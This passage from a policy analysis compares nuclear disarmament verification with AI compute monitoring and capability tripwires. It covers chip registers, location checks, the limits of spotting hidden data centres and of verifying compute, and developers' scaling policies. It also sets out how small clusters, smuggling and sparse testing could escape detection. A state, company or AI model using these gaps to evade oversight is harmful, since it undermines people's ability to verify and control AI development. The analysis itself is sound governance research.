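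Kelley complains that the inspectors, fearing that the Security Council might end their mission early, destroyed Iraqi equipment before they had finished studying it. They lost the chance, for example, to see how Iraq's designs for centrifuge rotors had evolved. His first lesson for future inspectors is to analyse the evidence before destroying it. But analysis delays destruction, and in 1991 nobody knew how long the inspectors would have.

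South Africa also destroyed its bombs in secret and shredded its papers, but it drew far less suspicion than Iraq. It had kept the records of its enriched uranium, so inspectors could check the most important ingredient without having seen the bombs, and it let them visit every site they asked for. Its government had chosen to disarm, while Iraq's had agreed to do so after losing a war. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, conclude from four cases of cheating that governments are more likely to break agreements that others force on them. They picked only agreements that had been broken, so we cannot tell from their sample how often forced disarmament succeeds.

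### Can states forget how to build a bomb?

In all four cases the specialists remained after the state dismantled its weapons. The CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), part of the Iraq Survey Group's findings, concluded that Saddam wanted to end sanctions while preserving the ability to rebuild his weapons. Dismantling delays rebuilding by a fixed time unless expertise fades, in which case the delay grows for as long as nobody practises.

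In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons by letting the skill of designing them fade. They interviewed American weapon designers and argued that bomb design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a job alongside others who have it and cannot fully write down. For instance, designers need years to learn how far to trust a computer model that only approximates an explosion. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a whole generation stopped designing and testing, its successors would inherit the documents but would have to reinvent part of the craft.

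The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from spies and still needed four years to test a copy. Britain had sent scientists to work on the American bomb, but its own project took more than five years. Both projects took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though both countries knew that a bomb would work.

A later American episode also fits the argument. When the United States set out to refurbish its W76 warhead, it found that it could no longer make one of the materials, codenamed Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the makers had kept few records of the process in the 1980s and that nearly all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The weapons laboratories had forgotten the process within about twenty years, even though the United States had maintained nuclear weapons throughout. They later recovered it, after delays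 and at considerable cost.

There is evidence on the other side. Between 1964 and 1967, three young physicists with no weapons experience designed a nuclear bomb from public sources for the Livermore weapons laboratory. Experts judged the design workable, though the physicists did not have to produce the nuclear material or build the bomb. China tested a hydrogen bomb 32 months after its first atomic bomb, while the United States took more than seven years. South Africa approved a limited weapons programme in 1974 and finished its first device in November 1979, with a tiny fraction of the Manhattan Project's workforce.

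Although people sometimes say that later programmes were faster, none of the programmes above matched the Manhattan Project, which took about three years to build a first atomic bomb. They were much cheaper and smaller, however, and some steps after the first bomb went faster. Knowledge that a design is possible, better computers and a wider market in precision machinery can make up for much of a newcomer's lack of practical skill.

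Unlike these programmes, a reconstituted one would start with people who had done the work before. For the first decade or two after dismantling, a state could rehire them, so fading skills would add little to breakout time. Iraq's capability may have declined sooner. The Independent reports that the Iraq Survey Group found the country's ability to rebuild a nuclear weapons programme "progressively decayed" after 1991. But Iraq was under sanctions and, for much of that time, inspection, and its plants were in ruins, so it is hard to say how much of the decay was lost skill.

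Inspectors also lose knowledge over time. Kelley reports that in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its files on the day-to-day work in South Africa, and that when some of them turned up in 2008, somebody shredded them. The inspectors who went there have all retired, and many have died. If the skill of recognising a bomb programme fades along with the skill of running one, detection delay grows too, which offsets some of the gain in breakout time.

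### Would total disarmament start a race to rearm?

The economist Thomas Schelling thought the central problem of disarmament was that states could still rebuild their weapons. In *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962), he pointed out that nothing short of "universal brain surgery" could erase the memory of how to make them. Disarmed states that went to war, or expected to, would start rebuilding. If the first to finish could dictate terms to the other, each would want to start early, if only because the other might. A crisis could set off this race even if neither side had wanted it. Schelling wanted the designers of disarmament to make sure that a small head start would be worth little, and did not conclude that disarmament was hopeless.

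In *The Abolition* (1984), the journalist Jonathan Schell drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact. He argued that the knowledge of how to build the bombs, which states cannot lose, could protect them. A government would know that it had nothing to gain from rebuilding its bombs and attacking, because its victims could rebuild theirs and strike back. Schell called this weaponless deterrence, in which "factory would deter factory". To make the threat of retaliation credible, he would let states keep a limited, agreed readiness to rebuild, along with defences against a small hidden arsenal.

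Schelling was less hopeful in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009) than he had been in 1962. He pictured a "nervous world" in which a dozen or so countries kept mobilisation plans on high alert and had lists of one another's nuclear plants to bomb first.

The terms used earlier make it possible to see where the two disagree. Suppose that two rivals have both disarmed completely. The first starts to rebuild and needs a breakout time of B₁. The second detects this after D, takes a further time g to decide, and then needs B₂ to build its own bombs. Its response delay R is therefore g + B₂, and the first state's lead is

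$$L = D + R - B_1 = D + g + B_2 - B_1.$$

If both need equally long to rebuild, the breakout times cancel and the lead is just D + g. Rebuilding in response can then never stop the first state from getting its bomb. It can only deter the attempt, or limit how long the advantage lasts. Some invented figures, with a detection delay of two months and one month to decide, show what changes the lead:

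| Situation (months) | B₁ | B₂ | D + g | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow to rebuild | 12 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Both quick to rebuild | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| First state better prepared | 6 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| First state reveals hidden bombs, rival slow | 0 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| First state reveals hidden bombs, rival quick | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

(A state that announces its hidden bombs saves everyone the detection delay, so only the month for deciding is left in the last two rows.)

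If one state starts rebuilding its weapons, deeper disarmament gives its rival more time for responses other than building a bomb of its own, but it does not shorten the first state's lead when both build equally fast. When both are slow to build, nine months remain between the rival's decision and the first bomb, which is long enough for pressure, sanctions or an attack on the half-built plant. When both are quick, the first bomb is ready before the rival has decided what to do.

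Hidden bombs reverse this. The more thoroughly an honest state has dismantled its industry, the longer a cheat with a few hidden bombs would be the only state with any. Schell's agreed readiness is a sensible answer to that danger, since it cuts the lead from 13 months to 3. But it does so by keeping every state able to rearm quickly, which Schelling thought would make for a nervous world. The designers of a regime have to decide which danger they fear more, and the choice depends on how well inspectors can rule out hidden stocks. The experience of Syria and Iraq gives little reason for confidence that they can.

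After disarmament, a country with enrichment plants for its power reactors, a stock of bomb-grade uranium or recently retired weapon designers would rebuild sooner than one with none of these, and would gain most from a race to rearm. Any agreement that covered only finished bombs would leave those differences in place.

The value of a lead depends on what the leading state can do with it. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop Stalin from building his own. This favours Schell, because even a four-year lead did not let the leader keep its rival disarmed. But the United States had used its first two bombs on Japan, which could not respond in kind. Schell's deterrence would be strongest if states scattered their means of rebuilding so widely that a handful of bombs could not destroy them, though scattered plants would be harder to inspect.

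Schelling's race can also start without anyone cheating. A government only has to believe that its rival may have started rearming, and in a crisis it might have only weeks to find out. In Iraq, most of the weapons were gone within the first year, but governments were still arguing about them after twelve years, even though inspectors were in the country for much of that time.

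## What can compute monitoring detect?

Inspectors in Iraq had to look for weapons that the government had built in secret. AI chips are easier to track at the start, because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and a monitoring regime could register each chip before it leaves the factory. But companies have already sold millions of chips that nobody registered this way.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide compute monitoring into three tasks: keeping known chips within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. As training becomes more efficient, smaller sites will be enough to break a given rule, and small sites are hard to find.

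### How a monitoring regime would work

No international agreement requires developers to declare the models they train above a certain size, but researchers have worked out roughly what inspectors would have to do if one did.

| Step | What happens | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register chips | Factories record each chip's identity, and owners report every move until it reaches a data centre | Sellers keep their own records; no international register |
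| Declare training runs | Developers report large runs | EU law requires notice of the largest models; no international duty |
| Log chip activity | Chips, or devices beside them, record what the chips are doing | Operators keep ordinary logs; tamper-resistant logging is still research |
| Re-run samples | Inspectors repeat small pieces of the declared work and compare the results | Research proposals; no site that rival states both trust |
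| Inspect sites | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Possible at once, wherever governments allow it |
| Search for undeclared sites | Analysts combine satellite images, electricity records, sales records and tips | Works for large sites |

The international proposals rely heavily on the less mature steps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists four mechanisms that these proposals assume and that "do not yet exist at governance grade": meters on the chips, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, enforcement built into hardware, and checks that protect private data. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also expect most methods to need years of development, but they argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a data centre and count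 the chips do not need chips that report on themselves. A regime that had to start soon would therefore be intrusive, because it would have to rely on this kind of access.

### Tracking new chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A register could start with these companies and track each chip through testing, packaging and installation. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today, partly because governments could halt production at any factory they couldn't track.

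Chips get harder to track after they are sold. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that smugglers can step in at each sale. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls, enough for 45 data centres with 10,000 chips each. The estimate is uncertain because researchers have to infer the total from the cases that investigators and journalists uncovered.

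American officials have mostly relied on trade records, tips and occasional visits. They have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a crate can reveal that a shipment was diverted in transit, but not that the chips were resold two years later.

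For that, regulators want to be able to ask an installed chip where it is. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the time taken. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go both ways, so a round trip of $t$ milliseconds limits the distance:

$$\text{distance} \le 100\,t \text{ kilometres}.$$

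A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres of the server, and replies to several servers narrow the area further. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays. The check can confirm that a chip is close to where it should be, but if the chip stops replying, investigators must find out where it went. The check also works only if the secret key stays inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem.

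Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared five kinds of location check: physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes the ping-based method. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met their standards for accuracy, security, repeatability and verifiability. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. They still recommend physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up a suspicious result.

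These checks have advanced quickly since mid-2025, when Barnett and colleagues found no working prototype. That December, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that monitors its customers' chips and can use server data and signal delays to estimate their location. On 30 November 2026, the company began requiring smaller cloud providers outside the United States to install it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, or about one in 200 of the world's advanced AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will make physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

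In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill whose tracking requirements it called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track the chips but never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

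In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has yet to pass. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the bill would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, but the CSET researchers judged inventory software too insecure to count as a location check. The bill would provide only for locating chips, not for switching them off, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out. Foster plans a stricter bill under which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could connect.

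Even a perfect location check reveals little about how a chip is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Some Chinese companies already rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of buying them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

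### Finding hidden chips

A register that started tomorrow would cover only new chips. Owners would have to declare the chips they already had, and inspectors would have to search for any that owners hadn't declared. If the register worked, inspectors would need to search only once, because no new chips could reach a hidden site afterwards.

Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI to estimate how much is already known about who owns frontier AI chips. Epoch counted 20.2 million of these chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million (78 per cent) to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

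An inspector may know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch's catalogue of data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips, or about 3 million. The share is low partly because Epoch looked only for large sites and used only public sources. A government with legal powers could locate many more. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips could fill ten hidden sites of 100,000 each, though nothing in the data suggests that anyone has built one.

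To find the buildings themselves, analysts mostly look for heat. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually has to stand outside or on the roof. The signs get weaker as the site gets smaller:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible | How unusual it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Cooling and power equipment on an industrial scale | Difficult to conceal |
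| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Very: only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Not very: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | Not at all: 43 per cent of US commercial buildings have similar units |

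The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so the figure in the last row implies that about 2.5 million have similar units. If an automated search wrongly flagged one in a thousand of these, inspectors would have 2,500 false alarms to check in the United States alone.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their evidence is one small study from 2025, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The largest site it missed used 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, or roughly 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies with better images may be able to detect even smaller sites.

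The study also included no sites that anyone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult. Their figure of 10,000 therefore does not guarantee that inspectors would find every larger facility.

Analysts can improve their chances of detection by combining methods that fail for different reasons. A building that looks ordinary from above may still draw an unusually steady amount of electricity. However, cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw steady power, and analysts need the electricity company's cooperation to see the records. Satellites don't need permission to fly over a country, as surveillance aircraft do, so they are the natural first filter where a country is not cooperating. Former employees and sales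 records can point to a site that none of these methods would pick out, but a small site has fewer employees and leaves fewer records.

Some proposed rules cover clusters far smaller than any of these methods can find. A treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 would require monitoring of clusters with 16 or more H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the sites that Clymer's program could find. Such a rule can work for registered chips, but inspectors would depend on informants and luck to find unregistered ones. How much this matters depends on what a small hidden cluster could do before anyone noticed it.

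### Checking what known chips do

Once inspectors know where a chip is, they have to establish what it is doing. In "compute accounting", the operator records what its chips did, and inspectors verify as much of the record as they can. They then assess whether the unverified part is large enough to hide a violation, so they do not need to understand every calculation.

The unverified amount, $U$, is

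$$U = (1-v)\,N\,r\,T,$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $r$ is the number of useful operations each performs per second, $T$ is the time in seconds, and $v$ is the share of the chips' capacity that inspectors have verified. The accounts are good enough if $U$ is below the number of operations that the agreement allows for a training run.

Take a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum for this kind of work. Existing proposals ban training runs above limits of between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. To enforce these limits, inspectors could leave at most these shares unverified:

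| Limit on a training run | Over one month | Over one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | Everything | 80% |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10% | 0.8% |
| 10²⁴ operations | 1% | 0.08% |

Accounting for compute is easy under the loosest limit and extremely demanding under the strictest. Unverified compute also accumulates, so inspectors have to keep a running total instead of resetting it every month. They would also have to add up the unverified compute from different data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

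One way to verify a record is to repeat some of the work. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Later the inspectors choose an interval at random, load the weights from its start, train on the data that the developer declared, and see whether they arrive at the weights from its end. If a fraction $f$ of the intervals is false and the inspectors repeat $n$ of them, their chance of catching at least one is

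$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If 1 per cent of the intervals are false, repeating 300 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false interval. If 0.1 per cent are false, the same chance requires 3,000 repeats. These figures assume that a repeat always exposes a false interval. In practice, the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, so inspectors need to know how large a difference hardware alone can cause.

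They also need somewhere to do it. No developer will hand its weights and training data to a rival's inspectors, so Scher and Thiergart propose data centres that both sides trust not to leak, though they admit these would be hard to create. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster, without needing a processor that both sides trust. The recordings would give inspectors raw evidence, but someone would still have to judge whether the recorded work was allowed, and the method would not help find undeclared chips.

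Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend several independent layers of evidence so that a weakness in one does not make the whole system fail. Three of their six layers are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could start on the human layers with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress on them.

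Cloud companies could provide a simpler check in the meantime. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests auditing how much computing capacity they supply to each customer. Nobody does this yet to enforce export controls, but it needs no new technology. An audit would show whether a customer had rented enough chips for a large training run, but not whether it had carried one out.

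### Why inference is harder to verify

These checks work better for training than for inference. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips constantly exchange updates to the weights. The run also leaves a series of saved copies of the model that inspectors can test. Inference consists of huge numbers of short, separate jobs. Each job can run on a small group of chips, its contents often belong to customers, and other copies of the model may be running elsewhere. As Scher and Thiergart point out, a rule about how people may use a model works only if inspectors know about all of the model's inference.

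Inspectors can use the difference in traffic to allow inference while blocking large training runs. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group that produces 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, at about 4 bytes each, needs to send out only 400 kilobytes per second. A single full update to a model with a trillion weights, at 2 bytes per weight, is 2 terabytes, which would take 58 days to send at that speed, and training a large model takes thousands of updates.

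That margin is enormous, but developers keep finding ways to train with less communication. The boundary between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, which is itself inference, and developers then adjust its weights according to the scores. Inspectors who want to exclude training from a site therefore have to limit its connections and also confirm that nearly all its capacity is going to the model and the customers that the operator declared.

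Inference matters more if models can do AI research themselves. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues think the evidence points to rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, though they are less sure how much it would speed up AI development. Under a treaty that limited only training, a laboratory could run thousands of copies of an existing model as programmers and researchers without declaring anything. If these copies discovered a more efficient way to train, the laboratory might be able to train the next dangerous model without exceeding the treaty's limit, even if all its training records were accurate.

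*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how governments might verify limits on the research itself. This is much harder than counting chips, because a model improving a training algorithm and a model fixing a customer's software may put the same load on the same hardware. To tell them apart, a person or program must examine the content of the work. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a few highly secure data centres and monitoring those centres closely. That could work for a new model whose developer has kept its weights secret, but not for an open-weight model, whose weights are already public.

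### What inspectors would learn

The content of the work is also what companies and governments most want to keep secret. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem helps explain why arms control agreements are so rare. A state needs to see enough to be sure that its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. If the rival cannot provide that assurance without exposing itself, there will be no agreement.

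An article in War on the Rocks applies their argument to AI and compares the problem with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept and how much spying to risk, not calculations of how many visits it would take to catch a cheat. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

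Two sides can agree on monitoring only if each will allow as much access as the other requires. In the 1963 test ban talks, the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. The United States might have accepted fewer if it had had better seismographs, and the Soviet Union might have allowed more if the inspections had revealed less.

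The gap between these numbers depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A large AI data centre is as visible from the outside as a silo, but like the fermenter it has many uses, and customers, researchers, spies and the army may all use its chips in the same week. Inspectors checking one training run could learn how quickly a country can bring its chips together, where its supply is weakest and how its best laboratory organises its work.

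AI that is better at spotting a forbidden training run in a set of records would also be better at extracting secrets from them, so better AI would not by itself solve this problem. A state has to consider what its rival could learn from those records both now and in ten years.

One reply is to design checks that reveal only whether the rules were followed. The operator's records would stay in its own data centre, where a secure device would examine them and report whether any training run had exceeded the limit. The operator should also be able to verify what the device had collected and passed on. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that both sides should vet the devices and that monitoring should cover only large-scale computing. However, each side has to trust the device to report accurately and leak nothing, and either may suspect that the other has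 tampered with it. The War on the Rocks article calls it conjecture whether such a device would hold up against a determined state.

Neutral inspectors would reduce the need for perfect devices. The same article describes an office, run jointly by the parties, that would receive a narrow set of records, compare them with the chip register and ask for a visit only if something did not match. The rival government would then see the office's conclusions instead of the data. But the office would hold information that both governments' spies wanted. Iran's complaints about the IAEA also show that neutral staff do not remove every fear. Each government would still have to convince the other that it was enforcing the rules on its own companies, a problem that Koopmanschap and Barten leave open.

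The article in War on the Rocks considers a less demanding agreement, under which the United States and China would have to declare training runs above a certain size and let monitors observe them, but could make the runs as large as they liked. Each would reveal some of its own work and get warning of what the other was building. In the rearmament example, a rival's lead grew the longer its preparations went undetected, and a declaration would cut that time to almost nothing. Governments might accept this more easily than a limit because they would not have to give up any project, and it would give them practice with the chip register and the monitoring devices.

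A government that expected a small lead to become permanent would probably still refuse, since warning its rival could make it lose that lead. Even if both governments agreed, either could still train a dangerous model after declaring it.

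## Do tripwire evaluations warn early enough?

Declaring a training run does not reveal what the finished model can do, so developers have to test it. In a tripwire evaluation, a developer sets a threshold for a test and promises to take some action, such as a pause, if a model crosses it.

A tripwire has five parts. For the risk that AI will help people make biological weapons, they might look like this:

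| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Feared capability | Advising a novice well enough to make and release a catastrophic weapon |
| Measurable proxy | Guiding amateurs through a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty |
| Threshold | A success rate below the level that would be dangerous |
| Testing interval | Every three months |
| Promised action | No release until the developer has stronger safeguards |

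Developers need a proxy test because testing the dangerous capability directly would mean asking amateurs to release a weapon. They have to set the threshold below the dangerous level of capability because models keep improving between tests and while developers prepare their response.

### Where the idea came from

AI companies began publishing promises of this kind in late 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay its work if they are not ready.

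His main example is a model that could give someone without relevant expertise a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He pictures someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. Under the commitment, the developer could release such a model only if even determined users reliably failed to get this help from it, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that could not meet these conditions should not even keep the model. People who disagreed about how soon such a model would arrive could still accept the commitment, since it would require little beyond testing until a model came close.

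In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) then proposed criteria for choosing tripwires. The capability should have the potential to cause enormous damage, for example a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion. The safeguards should also be hard to build, because a developer could add easy ones straight away without needing a tripwire. His six candidates included advice to non-experts on chemical and biological weapons, much faster discovery of software flaws, and the automation of AI research.

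Karnofsky also pointed out a weakness in companies' tests. Most involved tasks, such as answering questions about biology, that were much easier than the one the developer feared. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from dangerous, but one that passes could be safe or dangerous. He therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that were practical to run. If a model did well even on these, no practical test could show that it lacked the dangerous capability, so he argued that the developer should act as though it might well have it.

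### What the companies promise

These frameworks began as voluntary promises, though California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish them. Anthropic's promises have changed a great deal. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. More capable models would need stricter sets of safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.

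*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the company dropped its commitment to pause and its escalating levels in February 2026. Anthropic also dropped its unilateral commitment to protect its model weights against hackers working for governments, and now recommends this protection for the whole industry instead.

The policy in force since July is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems, and for automated research. Anthropic promises to maintain at least its existing protections against weapons misuse and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It promises to delay development only in two situations:

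- It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.
- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and it has not yet matched them.

"Highly capable" means a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research, so neither promise would apply to a model that was dangerous only because it could help make a biological weapon. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

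OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, the original version allowed OpenAI to develop a model further only if its risk after safeguards was High or lower. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* quotes the newer rules for hacking. A High model can automate either attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

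OpenAI requires models at the High capability level to have safeguards against theft, misuse, and harmful behavior by the model itself. Its rule for the Critical level begins "Until we have specified safeguards", which implies that OpenAI had not yet decided what protection such a model would need.

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company said it would pause further development or deployment, or add measures such as more precise tests, if a model reached one of its test thresholds before the safeguards were ready. It would choose the safeguards case by case.

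Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments in 2024, led Anthropic's rewrite. The company mainly argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since the declaration could trigger a costly pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, but think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

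A footnote already weakened the old promise to pause by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Even so, breaking a public promise would have been embarrassing. A company that has made no such promise must decide what to do after an evaluation crosses the threshold, which adds to the response delay, R.

### How large the margin must be

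Suppose that the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it, doubles every four months. In $t$ months it grows by a factor of

$$2^{t/4}.$$

That is about 1.7 between quarterly tests and 2.8 between half-yearly ones. The threshold has to be at least that far below the dangerous level, or a model that scores just under it in one test could become dangerous before the next.

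For example, suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can do tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and the developer sets its threshold at 20 hours. A model that can do 19-hour tasks on the day of the test triggers no action. It reaches 40 hours about 4.3 months later. A quarterly test would find it at 32 hours, with a little over a month left to respond. A half-yearly test would find it at 54 hours, about seven weeks after it became dangerous.

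The general rule follows from the inequality D + R < B. Crossing the threshold may not break any rule, but it starts the clock in the same way as a breach. If the dangerous level is $M$ times the threshold and ability doubles every $T$ months, then

$$B = T\log_2 M, \qquad\text{so the margin must satisfy}\qquad M > 2^{(D+R)/T}.$$

As with nuclear inspections, the longest D is the whole interval plus the time needed to run the tests and interpret the results. The margins below assume either that testing and response take no time, or that together they add four months:

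| Doubling time | Quarterly tests | Half-yearly tests | Half-yearly tests plus 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

A developer can stop its own training within days, which is an advantage over governments that enforce a treaty. But if it keeps training while it builds safeguards, the whole building time counts towards R. A developer that gives up its commitment to pause should therefore widen its margin or test more often.

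Anthropic has moved the other way. Its first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months and a sixfold buffer, measured in training scale and so not comparable with the figures in the table. In 2024 it dropped the fixed buffer and extended the interval to six months, or less if it scaled up its models by a set amount sooner. It said that quarterly deadlines had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones, and that nobody could yet predict how large the buffer should be. These reasons are sensible, but they don't make a longer interval safer.

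Smooth growth is also an optimistic assumption. Capabilities advance in steps as developers introduce new models, and one step may exceed the average growth for that period. Some dangerous abilities do not grow in line with task length.

### OpenAI's cyber thresholds in 2026

OpenAI's tripwire for hacking worked fairly well. In January 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that coming updates to Codex, its programming model, would reach the High level for hacking. He announced the first High rating on 5 February, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*.

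On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed test results for an unreleased model called Astra. The company had concluded the night before, after several days of testing, that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI began rolling Astra out on 3 September.

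The first High rating came only six months before the warning about Critical. A company that tested only in early February and early August could therefore have gone from one level to the other without warning in between. OpenAI may have tested more often, but its announcements do not show when Astra first gained the ability.

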